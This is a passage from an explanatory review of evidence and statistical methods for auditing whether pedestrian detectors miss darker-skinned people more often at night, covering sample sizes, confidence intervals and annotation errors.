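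In real darkness, a camera collects less light, and noise makes up a larger share of what it records. Light arrives as individual photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that receives 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Brightening the picture afterwards also brightens the noise. The camera may also keep its shutter open longer, which blurs anyone who is moving. At night the light comes from lamps, so one side of a person may be bright and the other too dark to see.

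Artificial darkening can also erase contrast through rounding, which real dimness need not do. Pixel values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. At a tenth of the brightness, a light-skinned face with a value of 120 in front of a wall with a value of 150 becomes 12 against 15 and can still be distinguished, but a dark-skinned face of 31 in front of a wall of 34 becomes 3 against 3 and its outline disappears. Rounding could therefore create a gap in detection between skin tones that a camera would not produce at dusk. It is unclear whether this happened in the experiment, but the result for naturally dim photographs is the better guide to real conditions.

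FACET is also an imperfect guide. Its images show people at work and at leisure, and a photographer usually chooses the exposure to keep the subject visible, whereas a camera on a moving car is limited to whatever light there is.

Pathiraja and colleagues also used CARLA, a driving simulator in which the experimenter controls the weather, the light and the pedestrians. A simulated car drove itself and saved an image every five seconds, about 1,000 for each set of conditions. The simulator also produces exact outlines of all pedestrians, so nobody has to draw ground-truth boxes by hand. Researchers can therefore compare the same figures in the same town at different levels of darkness, which isn't possible on real streets.

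In the simulation, skin tone had little effect on detection, but there was only one virtual figure for each tone, each with its own clothes, hair and build. A bright jacket on a dark-skinned figure could hide an effect of skin tone, and the effect of a dark coat could be mistaken for one. Changing only the skin of each figure would solve this problem. The simulated skin would also have to reflect lamplight as real skin does, which graphics software only approximates.

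Gustafson and colleagues, who created FACET, had already run a detector on its photographs and found that it performed worse on darker-skinned people. The difference was larger for people with coily hair. Because hair changes the outline of the head, this suggests that something other than the brightness of the skin may be involved.

The evidence is clearer for software that finds faces. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley, Wei and colleagues tested commercial and academic systems on photographs with added noise, blur and other disturbances. The systems made more errors on people with darker skin and on dimly lit photographs. These results don't transfer directly to pedestrians, because a picture of a face is mostly skin. On a pedestrian in long trousers and a coat, only the face and hands show, perhaps a tenth of the body, and the detector can also use the legs,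 the shoulders and the outline against the street. Clothing probably matters more than skin for most people on a cold night. Skin would make up more of the picture in summer, when people have bare arms and legs.

### The case for a real disparity

The current figures from Li and colleagues do not settle whether detectors perform worse on darker-skinned people, but there are serious reasons to think they do.

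Wilson and colleagues found the AP75 gap in all eight ready-made detectors, with and without occluded people, and in the detector they trained themselves. It did not depend on a single training run or choice of settings, and it was still about 5 to 6 points when they gave darker-skinned people more weight in training. The pedestrians were large and nearby, and AP50 was above 90% for both groups, which left little room for a difference in AP50. A loose box is not a miss, but if detectors pick up slightly weaker evidence of a darker-skinned person's outline, the same weakness could cause misses when the person is farther away or it is raining.

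This is plausible, but nobody has shown it for skin tone. The looser boxes may also come from the drawing conventions or luggage described earlier. The gap was also only 3.5 points among unobstructed people in the training images, who far outnumbered the obstructed ones.

The specialised detectors also provide some support. By day, all four missed darker-skinned people more often, by an average of 2.1 points. Because these detectors missed so many people, they had more room to show a difference than the general ones. But the general detectors had a gap of about the same size in the other direction on the same people. If dark skin itself made pedestrians harder to detect, both kinds of detector should show at least some sign of it. The specialised detectors may respond differently to skin, or to something associated with it in this sample, such as the streets where the two groups were walking.

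FACET strengthens the case because it is independent of BDD100K, with different photographs, different annotators and a better skin-tone scale. In the full set, two detectors did worse on darker skin. Pathiraja and colleagues found that the gap reversed after they selected photographs. This shows that the choice of images can easily change the result, but not that the selected photographs give the right one.

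Annotators can label skin tone only if they can see the skin, so the night-time comparisons leave out people in deep shadow. If dark skin is harder to make out in poor light, they may leave out more darker-skinned people than lighter-skinned ones. The darker-skinned people who remain would then be the better-lit ones, and the detector would appear to do well on them. This could explain the reversal at night in both BDD100K studies, but so could chance, or the darker-skinned people in the sample happening to be closer to the camera. The night-time figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't rule out a disparity among the people who are hardest to see.

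All of these tests also used old detectors. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, Mask R-CNN from 2017, DETR from 2020, and YOLOX, the newest, from 2021. They are research models that anyone can download, and a carmaker's own system may behave quite differently. Measuring skin-tone gaps in newer detectors also requires suitable images. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested YOLOv12 in 2025, but they compared postures, using the EuroCity images. Li and colleagues had considered labelling skin tone in those images but decided against it because they found too few darker-skinned people to compare.

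## How much a small night-time sample can show

If a different 530 people had walked past the cameras at night, the same detectors would have missed a different number of them. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a miss-rate gap it is

standard error = √( q(1 − q) ÷ n_D + p(1 − p) ÷ n_L )

where q is the miss rate among n_D darker-skinned people, p is the miss rate among n_L lighter-skinned people, and the gap is q − p. In about 95 of 100 large samples, the measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. Researchers therefore often report the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, as a 95% confidence interval.

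Because the group sizes are in the denominators, the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. With 119 darker-skinned and 411 lighter-skinned people and similar miss rates, the darker-skinned group accounts for 78% of the variance (the standard error squared). Doubling the number of darker-skinned people would shrink the standard error by 22%, compared with only 6% for doubling the number of lighter-skinned people.

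Li and colleagues do not report the group sizes at night, so 119 and 411 are inferred from their percentages. For example, 2.52%, 3.36%, 4.20% and 5.04% are 3, 4, 5 and 6 people out of 119. The daytime percentages likewise fit groups of 670 and 2,313 people. Adding the night and day sizes for each group gives 789 and 2,724, which match the reported totals.

### The night-time counts reworked

YOLOX missed 3 of the 119 darker-skinned people (2.5%) and 29 of the 411 lighter-skinned people (7.1%), a gap of −4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test and called a gap significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the true gap were zero.

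The usual form of this test assumes that the groups share one miss rate, so it pools them. The pooled rate is 32 out of 530, or 6.0%, and the standard error is 2.5 points. The gap is 1.83 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. The formula above uses each group's own miss rate and gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The resulting interval, −8.3 to −0.8 points, excludes zero, so the same counts are significant by one common method but not by the other.

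The simple interval is less reliable with so few misses. For the darker-skinned group alone, it runs from −0.3% to 5.3%, although a miss rate can't be negative. If YOLOX had missed nobody in this group, the interval would have had zero width, wrongly implying that a sample of 119 people can prove the detector never misses anyone.

*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) studied this problem for software that checks whether two photographs show the same face. When error rates were near zero, simple intervals and most bootstrap intervals (which come from repeatedly resampling the data) contained the true rate less often than they should. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably likely. For 3 misses in 119 people, it runs from 0.9% to 7.2%. The table uses Robert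 Newcombe's standard method to combine the two groups' Wilson intervals into one interval for the gap.

| Detector | Gap at night (points) | Simple 95% interval | Wilson-based 95% interval | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | −4.5 | −8.3 to −0.8 | −7.9 to +0.5 | 0.07 |
| RetinaNet | −8.3 | −13.5 to −3.2 | −12.9 to −2.1 | 0.012 |
| Faster R-CNN | −4.8 | −9.3 to −0.3 | −8.8 to +1.0 | 0.09 |
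| Cascade R-CNN | −3.9 | −8.0 to +0.2 | −7.5 to +1.5 | 0.12 |

Only RetinaNet, which missed 6 people in one group and 55 in the other, has a gap that is significant by both methods. But it is one of eight detectors, and eight independent tests with no true gaps would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.006. RetinaNet's p-value of 0.012 is above that. Widening its Wilson-based interval by the same rule gives −14.5 to +1.1 points, which includes zero.

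This correction is somewhat too strict here because the eight detectors were tested on the same people, so their results are correlated. The unpooled standard error would also give RetinaNet a p-value of 0.001, which passes the corrected threshold, but this method performs badly when there are few misses. RetinaNet's result is therefore suggestive but needs to be confirmed on other people.

The uncertainty is larger for detectors that miss more people. At miss rates of 44% and 47%, near the eight-detector average, a single detector's gap has an interval of about plus or minus 10 points. The average gap, −3.2 points, is estimated more precisely. Its standard error can't exceed the average of the eight detectors' standard errors, 2.9 points, so its interval is no wider than about −9 to +3. The data are compatible with equal miss rates, a gap of a few points against darker-skinned people, or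 a larger gap against lighter-skinned people.

Establishing whether darkness changes the gap is even harder, because the daytime gap is also uncertain. YOLOX's gap was −0.9 points by day and −4.5 at night, a change of −3.7 points, plus or minus 4.1 even by the simple method.

### How many people an audit needs

An audit that finds no significant gap is informative only if it would probably have found one that mattered. The probability that a test detects a gap of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample required. For a miss-rate gap it becomes

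n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ q(1 − q) ÷ s + p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − s) ] ÷ (q − p)²

where n is the total number of people and s is the share who are darker-skinned. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance threshold of 0.05 and the 0.84 to the power of 80%. In the original formula, the auditor can also subtract a tolerated gap from q − p. It contains another factor that depends on the share of positive cases, but in a pedestrian audit this factor is 1.

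Suppose a detector misses 5% of lighter-skinned and 7% of darker-skinned people, and a fifth of the sample is darker-skinned:

n = 7.84 × (0.0651 ÷ 0.2 + 0.0475 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,500

The audit needs about 1,500 darker-skinned and 6,000 lighter-skinned people, all photographed at night if it is measuring a night-time gap. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

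Singh and colleagues also show that the total is smallest when the audit samples each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes. In this example, that means about 2,400 darker-skinned and 2,000 lighter-skinned people. The total falls to 4,400, but the audit needs more people from the group that is harder to find. Adding lighter-skinned people helps only up to a point, because even with an unlimited number of them the audit would still need almost 1,300 darker-skinned people.

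The existing night-time sample has 119 darker-skinned and 411 lighter-skinned people. If a detector misses 7% of lighter-skinned people, the same formula gives this sample 80% power only if the detector misses at least about 17% of darker-skinned people. If it misses 14% of them, twice the lighter-skinned rate, the power is only about 54%, so the audit would fail to detect the gap almost half the time.

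Wilson and colleagues calculated that AP on their validation images was accurate to within 0.17 for the 100 darker-skinned people and 0.08 for the 387 lighter-skinned people. They wrote that they would need 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people to confirm a true gap of 0.05. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many large pedestrians.

Their estimate comes from a general bound, ±√(ln(k/δ) ÷ n), for k models and an error probability of δ. The estimate is rough, partly because the bound holds for any spread in the data and so doesn't tighten when a detector finds nearly everyone and results vary less. The bound's usual form, Hoeffding's inequality, is also tighter and would give ±0.14 instead of ±0.17. For miss rates of 40% and 45%, with the same 1-to-3 split, the formula from Singh and colleagues requires only about 1,000 people in one group and 3,100 in the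 other.

Other simplifications make the bound too optimistic. It applies to an average of independent results, one per person, but AP also depends on false alarms and on how the detector ranks its boxes. The 0.17 figure covers a single model, and covering all eight ready-made detectors together would raise it to 0.23. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude, and publishing it beside the results was unusually candid.

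### Many frames of the same person

All of these formulas assume that observations are independent, but video frames of the same pedestrian are not. A camera that records ten frames per second captures someone crossing the road dozens of times, in the same coat and under the same street lamp. If the detector misses the person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next.

The design effect measures the cost of this repetition:

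design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same person. At ρ = 0 every frame counts as new information, and at ρ = 1 all the frames together count as one. The formula follows from the variance of an average of correlated observations, which *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human ratings of AI output, uses to adjust its sample sizes.

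With ten frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The example above then needs about 8,300 ground-truth boxes of darker-skinned people and 33,000 of the others, which would come from about 830 and 3,300 people. Ten frames of one person count as only 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent observations, so the extra frames reduce the number of people needed, but not by much. At this correlation, even a thousand frames of one person would count as fewer than two.

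A much smaller correlation can matter when each cluster is large. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) tests models that predict how a video continues, using 27,000 trials from only 704 household videos. Maheshwari calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole videos, which made one interval 2.12 times as wide. The design effect applies to the variance, so it was 2.12², or about 4.5. With an average of 38 trials per video, the formula implies a correlation of only about 0.09.

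Treating repeated measurements of the same person as independent can also change a finding. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings by 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence (p below 0.001) that race and sex together had an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, this evidence disappeared, but the separate effects remained. A pedestrian audit with thousands of frames from a hundred people would face much the same risk.

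Auditors can handle repeated frames of the same person by resampling people instead of frames. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) does this for face recognition, resampling identities 2,000 times and recalculating the decision threshold each time. A pedestrian audit should also recalculate the confidence threshold if the testers chose it on the same images. When misses are rare, a Wilson interval is safer than a bootstrap, provided its variance is adjusted for correlated observations, as Fogliato and colleagues do.

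Repeated frames are less of a problem in BDD100K because each image comes from a different video clip, but people in the same image still share its light and weather. Li and colleagues' 2,233 BDD100K images have 3,513 skin-tone labels, or about 1.6 per image. Even a correlation of 0.3 within images would raise the required sample by only about a fifth. Night-time audits that use consecutive frames to enlarge the smaller group would need a far larger correction.

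### Repeating the test or the training

Li and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. This guards against faults and random variation in the computation. But a trained detector with fixed settings produces practically the same boxes each time it processes the same image, so if it misses 3 of 119 people in every run, the sample is still only 119 people.

Training a detector begins with partly random settings and presents the images in random order, so each run produces a slightly different detector. Wilson and colleagues report the standard deviation across ten such runs and warn that it measures only the randomness of training, not sampling error.

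In the night-time results, AP50 for the 15 darker-skinned people was 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs. If we treat AP50 as the share of people found, which is only an approximation, the sampling error is about 7 points for this group and about 8.5 points for the gap between the groups, nearly as large as the measured gap of 10.3 points.

### Auditing many groups at once

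Some audits divide people by skin tone, age and sex together, or use all ten tones of the Monk scale. To keep the results readable, researchers often reduce them to one number, such as the largest difference between any two groups or the standard deviation across groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that such summaries are biased upward. Chance raises the measured error rates of some groups and lowers those of others, and the summary includes this scatter in its measure of unfairness.

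Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 10% for every skin tone, and an auditor tests it on 530 people divided evenly among ten skin tones. With 53 people in each group, each measured miss rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The highest and lowest measured rates will then typically differ by about 13 points by chance alone.

For the variance across groups, the bias has a simple form:

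expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

The obvious correction is to subtract the last term. Lum and colleagues found that this gives a good single estimate but fails when combined with an ordinary bootstrap, because resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data. They simulated 100 groups with equal true performance and calculated 95% intervals. In 1,000 repetitions, the intervals based on the uncorrected and once-corrected variance never contained the true value. Their "double-corrected" intervals, which account for both sources of variation, contained it 99.7% of the time. In a model predicting income from census records, the true-positive rate seemed to vary by race and age, but after the double correction they could no longer rule out equal rates.

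The correction assumes that the individuals in each group are independent. With a design effect of 5.5, the real sampling variance is 5.5 times what the standard formula gives, so subtracting the formula's result would remove only 18% of the bias. An auditor with video data would need to calculate the standard error from people rather than frames.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, keep the results for individual groups but control the errors across all of them. Their method can "certify" groups by bounding each one's disparity so that all the bounds hold together with, say, 95% probability. It sets the width of the bounds by resampling the audit data many times, recording the largest deviation in any group each time, and using the upper end of these maxima. Groups with few members get wider bounds. The method can also "flag" groups that seem to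 fare badly. Its guarantee for flags is weaker, that on average no more than, say, 10% of them will be false, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false certificate.

An auditor could adapt the first procedure to the eight detectors by resampling the people and recording the largest deviation among the detectors. This would account for the detectors' shared test images and be less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

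Cherian and Candès also assume independent observations, and their guarantees are exact only for large samples. In one of their simulations, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 observations and 81% with 200. Resampling whole people or videos would be the natural way to adapt the method to video, but it would leave far fewer independent units, and the guarantee is least reliable in small samples.

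### Borrowing strength from larger groups

Another approach is to estimate a small group's error rate partly from similar groups. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) fits a statistical model to the scores that a medical prediction model gives to patients in different groups. Data on older women of one ethnicity, for instance, provide some information about older women of another. In tests where the researchers knew the right answer, the estimates improved most for the smallest groups. However, the confidence intervals were slightly too narrow, and an overly simple model could do worse than ordinary group averages. The method is harder to apply to pedestrian detection, because a person the detector misses completely has no box and therefore no score to model.

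Herlihy and colleagues model the error rate directly, using a regression that pulls uncertain group estimates towards the pattern of the other groups but allows a group to differ when the data support it strongly enough. In their hospital data, a sample of 5,000 patients included only six Hispanic women over 80, so a separate estimate for that group would be nearly useless. The method narrowed the intervals by up to 20% without making them less reliable. For the false-negative rate, which corresponds to the miss rate, the intervals were still so wide that they did not take the lack of a detectable difference as evidence that the groups' rates were equal.

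Both methods assume that the records are independent once the model accounts for group and other known characteristics. Repeated frames of the same person violate this assumption unless the analyst averages them by person or adds a term for each person to the model.

Pooling has a more basic limit when the aim is to find out whether the gap changes after dark. A regression can use the 670 darker-skinned people seen by day to improve the estimate for the 119 seen at night, but only by assuming that the gap is similar at both times. A model that allows a separate night-time gap avoids this assumption, but the estimate of that gap then depends mostly on the same 119 people. Miller and colleagues also caution that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on each other, which complicates comparisons between them.

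### What chance predicts for night-time studies

Suppose detectors' true miss rates at night are 7% for lighter-skinned people and 9% for darker-skinned people. A study of 411 lighter-skinned and 119 darker-skinned people would wrongly find a higher miss rate for lighter-skinned people about a quarter of the time, and two such studies would find opposite gaps roughly 37% of the time. With 69 and 15 people, as in Wilson and colleagues' night-time test, the gap would be in the wrong direction about 44% of the time.

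With groups of 411 and 119, this gap would be statistically significant only about one time in ten. A measured gap has to exceed about 5 points to reach significance in a sample of this size, so any significant result would overestimate the size of the true gap. If journals and newspapers mainly report significant results, the published gaps will be too large, and some will be in the wrong direction.

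In both night-time samples from BDD100K, error rates are lower for darker-skinned people, except with some of the specialised detectors. Two independent samples would show gaps in the same direction half the time even if there were no real gap, so this agreement is weak evidence of one. Further studies with about a hundred darker-skinned people at night should produce gaps that vary by several percentage points and sometimes change direction, even with the same detector and metric.

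## Assigning people to groups from dark images

In most pedestrian audits, an annotator labels each person's group from the same image that the detector processes. Poor light affects both, so at night the people the detector is likely to miss are often those whose skin tone, age or sex the annotator can't make out. This conflicts with standard audit methods, which assume that whether a person's group is known is unrelated to how hard that person is for the model. The assumption is reasonable for loan audits if applicants state their own group on a form.

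### Who ends up with a label

An annotator has to draw a ground-truth box around a pedestrian before anyone can assign that pedestrian to a group. A pedestrian too dim for the annotator to notice gets no box and is not counted in the miss rate, whether or not the detector finds them.

Wilson and colleagues showed crowd workers each person cropped out of the street image and asked them to choose one of four answers: lighter-skinned, darker-skinned, a person whose skin colour is impossible to determine, or not a person. A box needed two votes out of three to receive a skin-tone label. Of the 4,979 training boxes that passed the size limit, 1,466 (29%) did not receive one, and the researchers discarded them. Some of these boxes did not contain a person, but the rest showed people who were too dark, too hidden or too ambiguous to classify.

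The minimum size of 10,000 pixels had already excluded distant pedestrians. A person's area in the image falls with the square of the distance, so someone who fills 10,000 pixels at 15 metres fills only 2,500 at 30. The labelled sample therefore consists of large, nearby figures with visible skin.

It is unclear how many night-time pedestrians the labelling removed. The paper's text gives 144 large night-time pedestrians in the validation images, but the results table has only 84 with a skin-tone label, which would leave 60 unlabelled. Yet the paper also gives 487 as both the number of large people in these images and the number with labels, which would mean that all of them were labelled.

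To check the crowd workers' labels, Wilson and colleagues compared the share of people the workers labeled as darker-skinned (22%) with the share in their own labels (20.5%). But the two sets of labels cover different people, and the shares could be similar even if the workers and researchers would often disagree about the same person.

The age and sex labels show the effect of darkness more directly. In the daytime EuroCity images, Li and colleagues labelled age for 4,598 people and sex for 3,372, or 73% as many. In the night-time images, they labelled age for 4,233 and sex for 2,583, or 61% as many. For age, the annotators only had to tell children from adults, which is often possible from an outline, but identifying sex may depend on details that disappear in the dark.

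The detectors also did worse on the people without a sex label. Across all four image collections, the eight detectors missed an average of 20.9% of the people with a sex label and 24.3% of those with an age label. If everyone with a sex label also has an age label, the miss rate for the roughly 4,000 people with only an age label is about 38%. The detectors clearly had more trouble finding the people who were hard for the annotators to classify, though size and occlusion may explain part of the gap, and most of the images are from the daytime.

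High agreement between annotators does not rule this problem out. Li and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For sex, kappa was 0.80 in the EuroCity daytime images and 0.87 in the night images. Annotators are unlikely to judge sex better in the dark, so it is more plausible that they labelled only the clearer figures. Two people looking at the same dark image can also make the same mistake.

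### When dim figures drop out

Suppose 1,000 darker-skinned and 1,000 lighter-skinned people walk past a camera at night. Of the darker-skinned people, 600 are well lit and 400 are poorly lit. Of the lighter-skinned people, 750 are well lit and 250 are poorly lit. The detector misses 5% of well-lit people and 40% of poorly lit people in both groups. Annotators can label the skin tone of 90% of the well-lit people but only 20% of the poorly lit ones.

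| | Well lit | Poorly lit | Expected misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All darker-skinned people | 600 | 400 | 190 | 19.0% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 750 | 250 | 137.5 | 13.8% |
| Darker-skinned people with a label | 540 | 80 | 59 | 9.5% |
| Lighter-skinned people with a label | 675 | 50 | 53.8 | 7.4% |

The true gap is 5.3 percentage points, but the gap measured in the audit is 2.1. The audit also makes the detector look about twice as good as it is for both groups, because most of the people the detector misses have no label.

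This example assumes that annotators label both groups equally well in the same light. If dark skin is harder to make out in dim light, they might label only 10% of the poorly lit darker-skinned people, or 40 instead of 80. The miss rate among labelled people is then 7.4% in both groups, so the measured gap disappears. If they label only 5%, the measured gap is −1.2 points, and the detector seems to work better for darker-skinned people.

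Missing labels can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose half of each group is well lit, and the detector misses 10% of darker-skinned and 5% of lighter-skinned people in good light, but 60% of both in poor light. The true gap is 2.5 points. If only 90% of the well-lit people and 20% of the poorly lit people have labels, the measured gap is 4.1 points, because the audit excludes most of the poorly lit people, for whom the two groups have the same miss rate.

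Weighting can correct some of this if the auditor recorded how well lit each person was. In the table, dividing the number of labelled people by the share who received a label gives 540 ÷ 0.9 = 600 and 80 ÷ 0.2 = 400, which restores the original group. But the method assumes that annotators label both groups equally often in the same light. It also assumes that the poorly lit people with labels are as hard to detect as those without, which is doubtful, since annotators will tend to label the brightest of the dim figures.

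### When the label is wrong

Annotators also put people in the wrong group. Let q be the true miss rate for darker-skinned people and p the rate for lighter-skinned people. Among those labelled darker-skinned, a share a is really lighter-skinned, and among those labelled lighter-skinned, a share b is really darker-skinned. If these errors are unrelated to whether the detector misses someone, each measured rate is a mixture of the true ones:

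measured rate for the darker-skinned label = (1 − a)q + ap

measured rate for the lighter-skinned label = (1 − b)p + bq

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (1 − a − b)(q − p)

Random labeling errors shrink the measured gap, and the effect can be surprisingly large when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose annotators misjudge 10% of each group in a sample of 800 lighter-skinned and 200 darker-skinned people. They label 180 darker-skinned and 80 lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned, so 31% of the people with that label are misclassified, compared with only 3% of those labeled lighter-skinned. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of these shares. That factor is about two-thirds here, so a true gap of 6 points appears as 4. An auditor who knows both shares can divide the measured gap by the factor to recover the true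 gap, but this widens the confidence interval in the same proportion.

Errors that depend on the light are different because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a quarter of each group, the same 800 lighter-skinned and 200 darker-skinned people, is poorly lit. The detector again misses 5% of well-lit and 40% of poorly lit people, so both groups have a true miss rate of 13.8%. Now suppose annotators mistake 30% of the poorly lit lighter-skinned people for darker-skinned ones. This moves 60 people, all of them hard to detect, into the smaller group. Its measured miss rate rises to 19.8% and the larger group's falls to 11.6%, a gap of 8.2 points.

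Annotators who choose the more common group when unsure would cause the opposite error. If they labeled 30% of the poorly lit darker-skinned people as lighter-skinned, the measured gap in this example would be −2.6 points.

In the BDD100K street images, the general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people at night. Crowd workers mistaking many lighter-skinned people for darker-skinned people in dim light can't explain this result, because that error should have shifted the gap in the opposite direction. Possible explanations include workers choosing "lighter-skinned" when unsure, missing labels, or chance.

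### How reliably people judge skin tone from images

Whether a label is wrong depends on what it is meant to record. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, distinguish a person's true skin colour from the apparent colour in an image, which also depends on the light and the camera. They measure apparent colour because it is what a model receives as input. This is suitable for testing whether detectors perform worse on dark pixels, but not whether they miss darker-skinned people more often. Everyone's apparent colour is darker at night, so comparing people by apparent colour partly compares dim places with bright ones.

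Thong and colleagues measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and counted skin above 60 as light. When they used software to change the direction and strength of the light on a portrait, the measured lightness of the face changed by up to 6 points, enough to move someone from 63 to 57 and out of the light group. This happened even though their method ignores the darkest parts of the face, such as shadows and facial hair. The skin's hue, measured from red to yellow, stayed nearly constant.

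Real photographs vary much more. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) studied 345 volunteers who identified as Black or White. They pressed a calibrated colour meter, which supplies its own light, to each person's face and compared the readings with photographs taken by various cameras over several years under the same office lighting. The lightness of a single person's face varied by 38 to 39 points across photographs, about three times the 13-point difference between the two groups' averages.

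This comparison somewhat overstates the variation, because the range grows with the number of photographs and each person had about 18. The typical deviation was probably nearer 10 points, which is still close to the difference between the groups. The correlation between photograph and meter readings was only 0.45, but it rose to 0.92 when the researchers used a single camera and corrected for the brightness of a neutral grey background. A fleet of identical cars would avoid the differences between cameras, but its street images would vary far more in lighting than photographs taken in one office.

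Howard and colleagues also calculated how often a simple lightness cut-off would put someone in the wrong racial group. The error rate was 9.8% with the meter and 32% with the uncontrolled photographs. If an audit of two equally large groups misassigned a random 32% of each, the factor derived above would be 1 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.36, and a 6-point gap would appear as about 2 points.

Human annotators can do better than a cut-off because they can allow for the light. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) photographed 19 people in good and bad light and had Ellis Monk choose the reference labels on his own scale. Five trained annotators from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then rated the images. Their median rating was on average 0.78 tones from Monk's label, whether the light was good or bad.

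This is the best evidence that poor light doesn't have to ruin skin-tone labels, but it comes from posed photographs, each labeled by 25 trained annotators. Even a badly lit portrait shows far more skin than a pedestrian in a winter coat across an unlit road. When an audit merges the scale into two groups, an error of one tone can also put someone near the boundary in the wrong group. Annotators from different regions differed systematically too. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one subject a tone between 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose 5 to 7.

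Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings for each difficult image instead of the usual three. For researchers who can't afford this, they suggest keeping only images with acceptable lighting. That is sensible for collecting accurate labels, but in a night-time audit it would remove people in poorly lit images, whom the audit is meant to study.

In *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023), 165 people rated skin tone in portraits and in medical photographs that showed no complete face, and they agreed more about the portraits. Barrett and colleagues point out that part of this agreement may come from facial features that suggest a person's race rather than from skin tone. These features are harder to see in pedestrian images, because pedestrians often have their backs to the camera and at night a face may be visible only as a pale or dark patch. In the same study, whether the scale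 ran from light to dark or the reverse affected how certain each annotator was.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 papers that used skin-tone labels and found that 34 did not analyze how uncertain those labels were. They counted the paper by Wilson and colleagues among the nine with a thorough procedure, so the labels behind the best-known pedestrian results are better documented than most.

Poor labels can also lead to the wrong explanation for a gap in error rates. Howard and colleagues simulated face-recognition scores that depended on skin lightness but not on race, then used a statistical procedure to select the characteristics that explained the scores. With meter readings of lightness, the procedure selected lightness in 97% of runs and race in 17%. With lightness measured from uncontrolled photographs, it selected lightness in only 29% of runs and race in almost all. Race was correlated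 with true lightness and free of the photographs' measurement error, so the procedure attributed the effect of lightness to race. In the same way, a pedestrian audit with unreliable skin-tone labels could attribute an effect of skin tone to clothing or neighbourhood.

### Calculating the range of possible gaps

An auditor who doesn't know everyone's group can still calculate the range of possible gaps. In the table above, 655 people have no label, and the detector misses about 215 of them. If all 215 were darker-skinned and the other 440 lighter-skinned, the gap would be +28 points. If it were the other way round, the gap would be −23. Without further assumptions, the gap could be anywhere in between, so the measured gap of 2.1 points depends almost entirely on the assumption that people with labels are typical. If only 20 of the 2,000 people had no label and the detector missed 8 of them,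 the same calculation would give a gap between about 4 and 6 points.

These bounds require no assumption about why labels are missing. Statisticians call the approach partial identification, because the data narrow the answer without determining it. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, apply it to lending and health care, where institutions often have no record of people's race. An auditor may have one dataset that records decisions, outcomes and proxies for race, such as surname and postcode, and another, such as a census, that records the proxies and race. Kallus and colleagues prove that the two datasets do not determine the gap in true-positive rates, except under unrealistically strong conditions, and show how to compute the exact range of gaps that fit both. Informative proxies and additional assumptions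 narrow the range.

For a night-time audit, the second dataset might be labelled daytime images from the same streets, with location and clothing as proxies. The calculation would rely on these proxies indicating skin tone equally well by day and at night, which could be untrue if different people use the streets after dark.

A more common practice is to assign each person to the most likely group and treat the guess as a fact. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why this can badly distort a gap. In one of their examples, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who infers group from neighbourhood puts everyone in the rich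 neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B, and reports a gap of 100 points. In another example, a true gap of 10 points appears as 46.

Street lighting could cause the same problem. If one neighbourhood has better lamps than another, an auditor who inferred skin tone from location would attribute the lamps' whole effect on error rates to skin tone.

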